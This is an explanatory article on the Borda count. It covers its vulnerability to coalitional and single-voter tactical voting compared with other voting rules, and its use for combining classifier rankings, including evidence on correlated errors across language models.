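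Saari explained his result geometrically. If each possible electorate is a point, a small group can change the election's outcome only when the point is close to the boundary between two outcomes. The Borda count's equal steps produce symmetric regions with relatively little boundary, just as a square has a shorter perimeter than any other rectangle of the same area. But he expected the Borda count to do badly against large coordinated groups, because it gives each of their members so much influence. He also proved that every positional rule is the least susceptible to manipulation under some distribution of preferences.

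How the Borda count compares with plurality depends on the size of the group trying to manipulate the vote. With three candidates and random rankings, *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* finds the Borda count less susceptible than plurality to groups smaller than a quarter of the square root of the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, that means groups of fewer than 25 people, while groups of 200 or more can very likely manipulate either rule.

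A single voter can rarely manipulate a large election under any of these rules. Xia's *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) describes a series of proofs that the chance of success approaches zero as the electorate grows. For small groups, the square-root rule described earlier applies to many standard voting rules when rankings are random, so the choice among those voting rules changes a group's chance of success only by a constant factor.

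### Large coalitions

The Borda count does worse once large groups can coordinate. In *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002) worked out exactly which three-candidate elections a single voter or a coalition can manipulate. Assuming every possible tally was equally likely, they concluded that the Borda count is significantly more vulnerable than Copeland's rule.

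*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) is the broadest comparison for three candidates. It tests 54 rules on six kinds of electorate. The largest set of elections comes from German surveys from 1977 to 2008 in which people rated politicians. Treating every group of three politicians as an election produced 126,637 elections. The table shows how often a coalition could change the result to its members' benefit, and how often sincere voting elected the politician with the highest total rating.

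| Rule | A coalition can manipulate | Sincere voting elects the highest-rated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | 37.7% | 95.4% |
| Black's method | 23.1% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| Minimax | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Nanson's method | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 2.0% | 94.5% |

The Borda count does best in the last column, but minimax and Nanson's method come within half a percentage point and are less than half as vulnerable. Its advantage also assumes sincere voting, which is harder to rely on when tactical voting so often succeeds. Green-Armytage and colleagues expect successful burying to elect worse candidates on the whole, while compromising under plurality can elect better or worse ones.

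Black's method is less vulnerable than the Borda count because it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Under the Borda count, a majority that knows the other ballots can elect any candidate. For each opposing ballot, one member of the majority can submit the reverse ranking to cancel it out, and the remaining members can put their candidate first. So whenever the Borda count fails to elect a Condorcet winner, the majority who prefer that candidate to the actual winner can elect that candidate instead. In the earlier example with 51 ABC voters and 49 BCA voters, B wins, but if A's supporters all vote ACB, A wins with 102 points, against 100 for C and 98 for B.

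Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that changing a voting rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists never makes an election manipulable if it wasn't already, provided the original rule lets any majority decide the winner. Plurality and instant-runoff voting meet this condition.

Their ranking of the rules by resistance to manipulation is similar for American surveys, when opinions are mapped in eight dimensions, and when all tallies are equally likely. The results were unusual for random rankings, which make many rules almost always manipulable, and for voters on a single line, where a less familiar Condorcet method was more resistant than instant-runoff voting. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) also found that instant-runoff voting and its variants were generally the most resistant of 22 systems, but apparently not when voters and candidates lie on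 a spectrum.

A likely reason is that instant-runoff voting can eliminate a candidate in the middle who would beat every other candidate head to head. In the Alaska election described earlier, for example, Sarah Palin's supporters who preferred Nick Begich to Mary Peltola could have elected Begich by ranking him first.

### More candidates make the Borda count worse

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) extended the comparison to as many as 11 candidates. He started with a simple model in which a share θ of the voters all have the same ranking and everyone else picks one at random. In a large electorate, each rule has a threshold for θ below which a coalition can almost certainly manipulate the election and above which almost certainly none can. Rules with lower thresholds are therefore more resistant to manipulation.

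| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 11 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Nanson, Baldwin and Kemeny | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black's method | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 75% |

With 11 candidates, a Borda count is safe from manipulation only if more than three-quarters of the voters share the same ranking. To see why, suppose the shared ranking puts A first and B second among m candidates, and everyone who prefers B to A joins a coalition for B.

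1. The coalition contains half of the random voters, a share of (1 − θ)/2. Each member puts B first and A last, for a lead of m − 1 points.
2. The other half of the random voters sincerely put A ahead of B, by (m + 1)/3 points on average.
3. The voters with the shared ranking put A only one point ahead.

B therefore overtakes A if

((1 − θ)/2) × (m − 1 − (m + 1)/3) > θ,

which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1). This threshold approaches 100% as m grows. Extra candidates help the manipulators because they can put all of them between B and A, while the voters with the shared ranking can't increase their one-point lead without voting tactically themselves. Plurality has no such gap to stretch, so its threshold never exceeds one-third.

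Instant-runoff voting resists coalitions for a different reason. In Durand's earlier *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), the resistance comes from a candidate who has more than an equal share of first preferences in every set of remaining candidates, such as more than half against any one rival and more than a third among any three. Suppose A is such a candidate and a coalition wants to elect B, so it must get A eliminated while B is still in the race. Every voter who ranks A first among the remaining candidates prefers A to B, so none of them is in the coalition. Their votes alone give A more than an equal share, so A can't be in last place. In the model, any shared ranking, however small its share of voters, protects its top candidate in this way when the electorate is large enough.

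The model is unrealistic, so Durand checked it against two sets of real preferences. One has 11,215 profiles based on Netflix users' ratings, and the other has 10,044 based on ballots from 162 political elections. He made several slightly different versions of each original profile, and filled in missing rankings and broke ties at random.

With five candidates, the order of the rules in both sets closely matched the model, with two exceptions among less common rules. Coalitions could manipulate instant-runoff voting in fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles with any number of candidates from 3 to 11, while the Borda count became more vulnerable as candidates were added. The political elections were much less manipulable overall, so the order of the rules is more reliable than any particular percentage. Filling in short ballots at random may also misrepresent Borda counts that round up, because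 in those counts a ballot naming only one candidate already gives that candidate the largest possible lead.

### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

Coalition studies assume that manipulators know every ballot. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) instead tested how well a single voter can manipulate an election with only poll-like information. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote in simulated elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters.

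Each network received one voter's ratings of the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as first-preference totals, the winner under sincere voting, or the winner of each head-to-head contest. It then chose a ranking to submit. It learned in training from the rankings that would have worked best in each election. Holliday and colleagues measured its average gain over sincere voting as a fraction of the difference between the voter's ratings of the best and worst candidates. A badly chosen ranking could leave the voter worse off than a sincere one.

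They generated elections in three ways: with random ratings, with ballots that resembled a common ranking, and with voters and candidates placed on a two-dimensional map. They tested eight rules, including two recent Condorcet methods. Split Cycle removes the weakest majority from each cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten, and Stable Voting adds a way to choose among several such winners.

| Rule | What the networks learned |
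| --- | --- |
| Borda count | Highly profitable manipulation, even with small networks |
| Plurality | Profitable manipulation, mostly from the order of first-preference totals |
| Black's method | Profitable manipulation, probably because it sometimes uses the Borda count |
| Nanson's method | Some gains, but none on the two-dimensional map |
| Stable Voting | Almost no gain with 11 voters, more with 10 |
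| Instant-runoff voting | Small gains, although a fully informed voter could gain much more |
| Minimax and Split Cycle | Small gains, and none on the two-dimensional map |

Knowing who wins each one-to-one contest was enough to manipulate all eight rules when ratings were random or ballots were similar. Also knowing the size of each majority brought a substantial further gain only under the Borda count and Black's method, which makes sense because Borda scores depend on those sizes. With six candidates, first-preference totals were of little use for manipulating any rule except plurality.

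Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. Instant-runoff voting also did well, but its resistance depends more on voters' lack of information, because its networks captured a smaller share of the gain available to a fully informed voter than the networks for minimax and Split Cycle. A network that knew only the sincere winner still captured 30–40% of the available gain under instant-runoff voting, and almost nothing or less under the other two.

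The networks also learned to manipulate Nanson's method despite its NP-hardness, which matters little here because six candidates allow only 720 possible ballots.

These results apply to small committees in which one person votes tactically and the others don't change their votes in response. The networks were also trained on thousands of elections like those in the test. A committee member has far less experience, though software could provide similar help.

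### What people do in the laboratory

The Borda count's vulnerability to manipulation matters less if voters don't exploit it. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, had 144 people vote in committees of three, using a Borda count with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. They set each person's preferences by paying that person different amounts depending on which option won.

One of the three members had the preferences ABCD and knew that the other two had BACD and CBAD. If everyone voted sincerely, B won with 10 points to A's 9. The informed member could elect A by voting ADCB, which gave A 9 points and B and C 8 each. This raised the member's payoff from 9 to 14 units of the experiment's currency, but if another member voted unexpectedly, C might win and the payoff would be only 3.

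In two versions of the experiment, only 11% and 17% of informed members cast a ballot that would have elected A if the others were sincere. About 47% instead moved B to first place, which was also insincere but protected their second choice by widening B's lead from one point to three. When informed members had also seen the other two ballots, they used 50% and 52% of their opportunities to get a better result. Changing which outcome paid everyone equally made no significant difference, so uncertainty about the other votes, rather than concern for equality, seems to have deterred many people.

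Kube and Puppe regard about half as an upper limit for real elections because they are more complicated. That may be too optimistic. Their participants voted only three times, once in each role, and learned the results only at the end, so they had little chance to learn which tactics worked. Members of a real committee may know each other's views and meet for years.

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared the Borda count with plurality and approval voting, in which voters name every candidate they find acceptable. Under plurality, people voted sincerely most often and also most often chose the best response to how others voted. They did both least often under the Borda count. Insincere ballots can therefore misrepresent what voters want even under a rule that is hard to manipulate well.

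### Which order of the rules holds up?

The Borda count is more vulnerable to manipulation by coalitions than plurality, the main Condorcet methods and instant-runoff voting, both in the German surveys and in Durand's data on real preferences. Instant-runoff voting is the most resistant of these, except perhaps when voters' positions fall on a single line. The Borda count is also among the easiest rules for a single voter with partial information to manipulate in a small committee.

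Whether the Borda count is easier to manipulate than plurality depends on the measure used when groups are small and there are three candidates. The comparison between instant-runoff voting and minimax also depends on the measure, because instant-runoff voting resists coalitions better but minimax does better overall against the neural networks.

In the table below, minimax represents the Condorcet methods, and the percentages come from Green-Armytage and colleagues' three-candidate elections based on German surveys.

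| | Borda count | Plurality | Instant-runoff voting | Minimax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical tactic | Burying a strong rival, sometimes with compromising | Compromising on a stronger candidate | Compromising to save a candidate from early elimination | Burying a Condorcet winner to create a cycle |
| Useful information | The front-runners and the size of one-to-one majorities | The order of first-preference totals | The likely order of elimination | The winners of one-to-one contests |
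| Elections a coalition can manipulate | 37.7% | 22.5% | 2.0% | 15.4% |
| Bad outcome to fear | Both sides bury, and a candidate most voters rank last wins | Voters fail to unite, and a Condorcet loser wins | A Condorcet winner drops out early | Both sides bury, and a candidate most voters rank last wins |

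## How does a Borda count combine classifiers?

When several classifiers label the same input, such as an image of a word, a Borda count can treat the possible labels as candidates and each classifier's ranking of them as a ballot. Classifiers have no interests of their own, so manipulation isn't a concern, and the goal is for the winning label to be correct as often as possible.

Tin Kam Ho, Jonathan Hull and Sargur Srihari, who wanted computers to read badly printed text, introduced the Borda count to classifier combination in *Decision Combination in Multiple Classifier Systems* (1994). *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) is one of the later papers that cite it for the method.

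### Labels, rankings and scores

Tulyakov, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Review of Classifier Combination Methods*, distinguish three kinds of output. A classifier that reads handwritten digits might return:

- **one label**, such as 7
- **a ranking**, such as 7, 1, 9 and so on, from most to least likely
- **scores**, such as .80 for 7, .15 for 1 and .03 for 9.

Sorting a classifier's scores gives a ranking of the labels, and the top of the ranking gives a single label. Any classifier can produce a label, according to *Combining Label Outputs*, a chapter of Ludmila Kuncheva's textbook on combining classifiers. Kuncheva considers rankings especially suitable for problems with many labels, such as recognising characters, faces or speakers.

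Georgiou (2015), in *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms*, describes how to use a classifier's past mistakes to turn its single label into a ranking. Suppose that when a classifier returned 7 in tests, the true digit was 7 in 80% of cases, 1 in 15% and 9 in 5%. Whenever it returns 7, one can submit the ranking 7, 1, 9. This ranking reflects how often the classifier confuses these digits in general, so it adds no information about the particular image beyond its label.

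### Why not use the scores?

Ho, Hull and Srihari chose rankings because scores from different classifiers are not on comparable scales. One classifier may report a probability, another a similarity and a third a distance. Suppose a template matcher gives label A a score of 812, B 790 and C 640, while a neural network gives them 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02. Adding the scores puts A first by 812.05 to 790.93, and the network has almost no influence because its scores are so small.

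Rescaling the scores can help. Min-max normalisation subtracts each classifier's lowest score and divides by its range, so that its scores run from 0 to 1. B then wins by 1.87 to 1.03. But if the range comes from past data in which one outlier scored 5,000, the matcher's scores for A and B shrink to .04 and .03 and barely affect the result. Tulyakov and colleagues describe several alternatives, including one based on medians that is less sensitive to outliers, but report that researchers have not agreed on a standard method.

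Rankings avoid the problem because a classifier's ballot changes only if the order of its scores changes. Rankings are also comparable across inputs. A smudged image may lower all of the matcher's scores without changing their order.

The matcher barely separated A from B while the network strongly favoured B, but their ballots, ABC and BAC, don't record this difference, so A and B tie at 3 points each. Tulyakov and colleagues point out that most modern classifiers provide scores and that rank voting discards valuable information. Using ranks therefore makes most sense when the scores are hard to compare or unreliable.

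### From scores to a label

With m labels, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run every classifier on the input.
2. Sort each classifier's labels from best score to worst. If the score is a distance, the smallest comes first.
3. Give the label in position r on each list m − r points.
4. Add up each label's points from all the lists.
5. Return the label with the highest total, or the whole ranking if a later program will use it.

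Combining classifiers with a Borda count requires no training data beyond what the individual classifiers needed. With two labels, first place is worth 1 point and second place 0, so the Borda count is the same as majority voting.

If a classifier gives several labels the same score, each can receive the average of the points for the places they occupy, as in the averaging convention for tied candidates. If labels tie on total points, a program might choose the one that the most accurate classifier ranks highest.

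Many classifiers return only their top few guesses. *A Comparative Analysis of Decision-Level Fusion for Multimodal Driver Behaviour Understanding* (2022) notes that a Borda count on such lists relies on the true label being among each classifier's top k. The penalty for a missing label depends on the convention for scoring incomplete ballots. Suppose four classifiers each list their top 10 words out of 1,365.

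| Convention | Points for listed words | Points for each unlisted word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding up | 1,364 down to 1,355 | 0 |
| Averaging | 1,364 down to 1,355 | 677 |
| Rounding down | 10 down to 1 | 0 |

Under rounding up and averaging, a word's position on a list changes its score by at most 9 points, while appearing on the list at all adds hundreds. If the true word comes first on three lists but is missing from the fourth, it loses to any word that appears on all four, even one in tenth place on each. Under rounding down, the true word scores 30 points, and a word on all four lists needs an average position better than 3.5 to beat it. When the lists are short and the set of labels is large, missing one list therefore hurts the true word much less under rounding down.

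### An example in which the methods disagree

Suppose three classifiers give the following scores to four labels.

| Label | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Average score | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | .90 | .90 | .10 | .63 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| B | .06 | .06 | .40 | .17 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| C | .03 | .03 | .30 | .12 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| D | .01 | .01 | .20 | .07 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

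Majority voting chooses A by two votes to one, and A also has by far the highest average. But the Borda count chooses B, just as it can reject a majority's first choice in an election.

The Borda count ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Classifiers 1 and 2 each put A ahead of B by .84, which counts as one step. Classifier 3 puts B ahead of A by only .30, but this counts as three steps because C and D come in between.

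B is a poor choice if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of .90 are correct 90% of the time. If the four labels are also equally common and the classifiers err independently for any given true label, each label's probability can be found by multiplying its three scores and rescaling the products to add up to 1. A then has a 98% chance of being correct, and B has less than 2%.

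But classifiers are often overconfident. Suppose accurate scores for Classifiers 1 and 2 would have been .40 for A, .35 for B, .15 for C and .10 for D. The averages would then be .37 for B and .30 for A, so averaging would also choose B. The correction doesn't change the order of the labels, so B wins the Borda count 7–6 with either set of scores. The Borda count therefore reaches the better answer without anyone measuring how overconfident the classifiers were.

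Averaging the classifiers' scores can reduce the effect of smaller errors. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) cites earlier work by Josef Kittler and colleagues in which averaging did best among several simple rules. They attributed this to its low sensitivity to errors in individual scores. Ranks are more useful when the errors are large, or when one classifier's scores are consistently more extreme than another's.

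Researchers in combinatorial fusion analysis, a framework for combining scoring systems, have tried to measure when this is true. They list each classifier's scores from highest to lowest, ignoring which label received which score, and call the distance between two such lists *cognitive diversity*. In the example, it is 0 between Classifiers 1 and 2, and .59 between either of them and Classifier 3. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) cites a 2005 result that combining ranks tends to work better than combining scores when this diversity is large. *Diversity-Aware Ensemble of Quantum-Classical Models via Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) describes the result as a theorem and adds that each system must also perform fairly well on its own.

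The Borda result also depends on which labels are available. If the designer removed C and D, A would win the Borda count by 2 points to 1. Large sets of labels often contain near-duplicates, such as "form" and "farm" in a word list, and these can affect the count as clones do in an election.

### Giving better classifiers more weight

An ordinary Borda count gives the weakest classifier as much influence as the best. A weighted Borda count instead multiplies each classifier's points by a weight. If r(x, j) is the position of label x on classifier j's list, the score is

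W(x) = the sum, over all classifiers j, of w(j) × (m − r(x, j)).

(Georgiou uses the same name for weights on positions, which is the general positional rule.)

The simplest weights are the classifiers' accuracies on a set of labelled examples. Suppose Classifiers 1 and 2 in the four-label example are each 90% accurate and Classifier 3 is 50% accurate. Then A scores .9 × 6 = 5.4 and B scores .9 × 4 + .5 × 3 = 5.1, so A wins. If Classifier 3 were 60% accurate, A and B would tie.

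Weighting classifiers by accuracy is crude. A classifier that is 95% accurate makes half as many errors as one that is 90% accurate, but gets only slightly more weight. The weights also don't reflect whether two classifiers make the same mistakes.

Ho, Hull and Srihari therefore learned the weights from data with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Their 1992 paper *Regression approach to combination of decisions by multiple character recognition algorithms* had already used it to combine rankings of degraded printed characters and handwritten digits, and the combination outperformed every individual classifier.

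Each training example consists of one input and one possible label. The predictors are the points x₁, x₂, … that the label received from each classifier, and the outcome is whether the label is correct. With 1,365 words, each training image therefore supplies one correct example and 1,364 incorrect ones. If p is the probability that the label is correct, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

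The regression finds the values of α and the β's that make the training data most likely. For a new input, the program calculates the right-hand side for every label and chooses the label with the highest value. Since α is the same for every label, it doesn't affect the order, and the result is a weighted Borda count with the β's as weights. Equal β's give the ordinary Borda count.

If Classifier 1's weight, β₁, is 0.7, moving a label up one place on that classifier's list doubles the odds that the label is correct, as long as its positions on the other lists stay the same. As in the ordinary Borda count, every step on a list counts equally, so moving from second place to first has the same effect as moving from 1,000th to 999th.

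### How the regression exposes redundant classifiers

A copied classifier distorts an ordinary Borda count just as a voter who copies another's ballot does. Classifiers 1 and 2 in the example have identical scores, which could mean that two different programs agree or that they are practically the same program. If they are the same, A's two-to-one majority becomes a one-to-one tie, and the earlier 98% chance that A is correct falls to 72%, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

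Logistic regression estimates all the weights together, so it can account for such overlap. If two classifiers always produce the same ranking, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, and that sum equals the weight that one of them would have received alone. If their rankings are nearly the same, the regression may give most of the weight to one and almost none to the other.

An accurate classifier can therefore get a weight near zero because it adds little to what the others provide. The weights of near-copies are also unstable, since changing a few training examples can shift weight from one to the other. A safer way to test whether a classifier is redundant is to refit the model without it. If the predictions on new data are just as good, the designer can leave it out and save computation.

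*InFusionLayer* (2026), a tool for combining classifiers by scores or ranks, can weight each classifier by its accuracy or by its *diversity strength*, which is based on cognitive diversity. Cognitive diversity compares the pattern of the scores and ignores the labels. Two classifiers with opposite rankings have a diversity of 0 if their sorted scores are the same, so this measure can't replace a check for shared mistakes.

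### The 1994 word-recognition test

Ho, Hull and Srihari tested their methods on images of printed words. Four classifiers ranked 1,365 possible words for each of 1,384 test images. The table shows how often each method put the correct word first and roughly how many images it got wrong.

| Method | Accuracy | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single classifier | 86.1% | 192 |
| Borda count | 87.4% | 174 |
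| Weights from logistic regression | 90.7% | 129 |
| Weights that depend on which classifiers agree | 93.9% | 84 |

The ordinary Borda count got only about 18 more images right than the best classifier alone. That difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if exactly one of the two was right on fewer than about 85 images. Learned weights helped much more, removing a third of the best classifier's errors.

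For the last method, they grouped the images by which classifiers agreed on the top word and used separate weights for each group. This helps because agreement is evidence about which classifiers to trust on a particular image. If two usually unrelated classifiers choose the same word out of 1,365, they are probably right, but under fixed weights each counts the same whether or not they agree. When all four choose the same word, that word wins with any positive weights.

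The extra accuracy requires training data. The first choices of four classifiers can match in 15 different patterns, from all the same to all different, and each pattern that gets its own weights needs enough training examples. The ordinary Borda count needs none, so the methods being compared use different amounts of information. The result also comes from a single task and four particular classifiers.

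### When one classifier is right and another is far off

A weighted Borda count can still fail when one classifier ranks the correct label first and another ranks it very low. *A Probability Model for Combining Ranks* (Melnik, Vardi and Zhang, 2005) reports results from two face-recognition programs that ranked 1,196 people for each photograph. In one set of about 400 photographs, both programs ranked the right person first in 252 cases, but in two cases one program ranked the right person first and the other ranked them 33rd.

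Suppose someone else is fifth on one list and sixth on the other. The right person's ranks add up to 34 and the other person's to 11, so the Borda count chooses the wrong person. Another method, *best rank*, scores each label by its highest position on any list. It chooses the right person here but often produces ties, because every classifier's first choice has a best rank of 1. In the four-label example, A and B would tie.

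Melnik, Vardi and Zhang's *Mixed Group Ranks*, published in 2004, combines the two approaches. For two classifiers that rank a label in positions r₁ and r₂, it chooses the label with the lowest value of

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₁₂ × (the smaller of r₁ and r₂).

This is a weighted Borda count if w₁₂ is 0, and best rank if w₁ and w₂ are 0. With w₁ and w₂ both set to 1, the person ranked first and 33rd beats the one ranked fifth and sixth if w₁₂ is above 5.75. With more classifiers, every possible group of them has a weight, so four classifiers need 15 weights and ten need 1,023.

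In the 2005 paper, Melnik and colleagues also replaced the formula with the observed frequency for combinations of ranks that were common enough to provide sufficient data, such as first on both lists. This improved the average rank of the right person in 9 of 12 experiments, usually by a small amount.

### Why more classifiers may not help

Classifiers can make the same mistakes even when they aren't copies of each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that 71 language models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

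Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from different makers can make the same errors, so designers have to check for overlap on labelled data.

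*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents such dependence with a hidden factor that affects all the models on a question, plus separate noise for each model. As with correlated voters, adding models helps only up to a point. Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time. If the hidden correlation between every two models is 0.5, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below about 12%, however many models vote. If the correlation is 0.1, the error rate can fall to about 0.4%.

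Shared errors can make a vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

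That vote used only each model's first choice. A Borda count might recover some of the lost answers, depending on where the models that are right rank the popular wrong answer. Suppose there are four options, and nine of the 15 models put the same wrong answer first and the right one second. If the other six put the right answer first and the popular wrong one last, the right answer wins by 18 − 9 = 9 points. If those six put the wrong answer second, the right answer loses by 3. Many of the other models are likely to rank second a wrong answer that nine models put first, so the Borda count would often pick the same wrong answer as the majority vote.

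## Does it classify better than majority voting or averaging?

The Borda count usually doesn't classify better than majority voting or averaging. In published tests, it beats plurality voting on some datasets and loses on others, mostly by a percentage point or two. With more than two labels, averaging the classifiers' scores tends to do better, and a combiner trained on labelled examples does better still. The Borda count is most useful when the classifiers' scores aren't comparable and there are no labelled examples for learning weights.

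### Tests from 2002 to 2018

Handwriting research produced several early comparisons, including *An overview and comparison of voting methods for pattern recognition* (van Erp, Vuurpijl and Schomaker, 2002). *Multiple Classifier Combination for Character Recognition* (Rahman, Alam and Fairhurst, 2002) combined four programs that read handwritten digits. Individually, the programs classified 72% to 86% of the images correctly. A Borda count of their rankings classified 90.77% correctly, compared with 90.59% for a simple majority vote and 90.85% for a logistic regression.

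Even the Borda count's small lead over majority voting comes from the majority vote declining to label slightly more images. Of the images that each method did label, the Borda count got 93.6% right and the majority vote 93.8%.

Shervin Malmasi later tested the Borda count on written language in two papers. In *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization*, Malmasi and Dras tried to identify a writer's first language from an essay in a second language, which was English, Chinese or Norwegian. They trained one classifier on each type of feature, such as word pairs or parts of speech, and combined the classifiers in several ways. In *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech*, Malmasi and Zampieri (2018) sorted 14,509 tweets into hate speech, other offensive language and inoffensive text.

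| Task | Labels | Classifiers | Borda | Plurality | Average score | Trained combiner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 4 | 90.8% | 90.6% (majority) | – | 90.9% |
| English essays | 11 | One per feature type | 81.5% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Chinese essays | 11 | One per feature type | 66.4% | 68.5% | 71.1% | 75.9% |
| Norwegian essays | 10 | One per feature type | 76.7% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 81.0% |
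| Tweets | 3 | 16 | 77.1% | 76.5% | 77.6% | 79.8% |

According to both papers, the most obvious advantage of the Borda count is that a label can win even if another label has a majority of first preferences. In their four tests, the Borda count beat plurality twice and lost to it twice, so this property did not consistently improve classification. Averaging beat the Borda count in all four tests.

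The English test set has only 1,100 essays, so the one-point gap between the Borda count and plurality there is about 11 essays and could be chance. But Malmasi and Dras also cross-validated both methods on the other 11,000 essays, repeatedly training on some and testing on the rest. Plurality scored 82.6% and the Borda count 81.2%, a gap of about 150 essays, which is statistically significant however much the two methods' errors overlap.

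Most of the classifiers behind these older results were simple statistical models trained on hand-chosen features, so their accuracies are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The comparison between combination rules is more likely to still hold, because it depends on the rankings and scores and not on how a classifier produced them.

### Fifty random classifiers

Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2019) ran a much broader test in *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)*. They trained groups of 5 to 50 classifiers on each of 23 standard datasets, choosing randomly among decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and randomizing many of the settings. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

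With 50 classifiers, voting clearly beat the best single classifier, but the choice of voting rule hardly mattered. The average scores were .907 for plurality, .906 for both Copeland's rule and the Kemeny ranking, .904 for the Borda count and .900 for averaging. The best single classifier in each group averaged .866.

Those averages combine opposite results for datasets with two labels and datasets with more. On the eleven datasets with two labels, all the voting rules reduce to majority voting, which beat averaging on ten. The largest gap was on a dataset of spam and legitimate emails, where voting scored .94 and averaging .88. Averaging also varied far more from run to run on that dataset, as you'd expect if a few classifiers sometimes gave extreme scores. On the twelve datasets with more labels, averaging beat the Borda count on eight.

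The table compares the Borda count with plurality on those 12.

| Number of labels | Datasets | Borda ahead | Tied | Plurality ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 to 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 or 26 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The evidence that the Borda count works best with five to seven labels is weak. Most of the gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs, and the Borda count won the three-label test on tweets. The two losses in the last row are more convincing, with the Borda count scoring .948 against .986 on a dataset of spoken vowels with 11 labels, and .931 against .959 on one of printed letters with 26.

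### When the lower ranks help

A Borda count can only improve on plurality if the rankings below first place contain useful information. Cornelio and colleagues give an example where those rankings are useful. As in the earlier four-label example, two of three classifiers put one label first, but another label wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Here, no classifier ranks the winner lower than second, and averaging also chooses it, by .33 to .30.

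The lower places in a ranking can also be random. Suppose a classifier recognises the right label half the time and puts it first, with the others in random order below it. The rest of the time, its entire ranking is random. We can compare how clearly each rule separates the right label from a particular wrong one.

As independent classifiers are added, the right label's expected lead grows in proportion to their number, but the random variation in the lead grows only with the square root of that number. The number of classifiers needed is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the expected lead from one classifier divided by its standard deviation. With m labels, this square is

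- 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/m) for plurality
- 1/3 for the Borda count.

The Borda count therefore needs 3/(1 + 4/m) times as many classifiers as plurality to separate the two labels equally well. That is about 1.3 times as many with three labels, 2.2 times with 11 and 2.6 times with 26. The ratio rises with the number of labels because more useless lower ranks affect the scores.

This may explain the results for vowels and letters. A decision tree often gives one label a score of 1 and all the others 0, so the rest of its ranking is arbitrary. Most of the classifiers were also accurate on these datasets, so there were few mistakes for the lower ranks to correct.

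Malmasi and Dras also checked how often the right language was among the two with the most first-choice votes. For Norwegian essays, it was in the top two 13.6 percentage points more often than it came first, compared with 9.5 points for English and 8.4 for Chinese. Norwegian was also the only one of the three on which the Borda count beat plurality, which suggests that the Borda count may help more when the right answer often comes second. Three datasets are too few to establish this pattern, but designers can run the same check on their own labelled data before choosing a rule.

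### What training adds

A combiner can benefit from using the scores, from training on labelled examples, or from both. We can separate these benefits in the results for English essays, because Malmasi and Dras trained the same combiner, linear discriminant analysis, once on first choices alone and once on scores.

| | First choices only | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 82.5% (plurality) | 83.3% (averaging) |
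| Training | 84.7% | 86.8% |

Training helped more than using scores did. The Borda count used each classifier's full ranking but reached 81.5%, lower than every other method in the table, including the two that used only first choices.

A trained combiner can also use the support for one label as evidence about another, which even a weighted Borda count can't do. *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion* (Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin, 2001) describes a simple way to do this. For each label, the method takes the training examples with that label and averages each classifier's score for every label. A new input then gets the label whose average scores are most similar to its own.

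Malmasi and Dras's best system, for example, was least accurate on Hindi and Telugu. If essays by Telugu speakers typically get high scores for both languages, the averaged pattern for Telugu includes a high score for Hindi. In a Borda count, any points for Hindi only make Telugu less likely to win.

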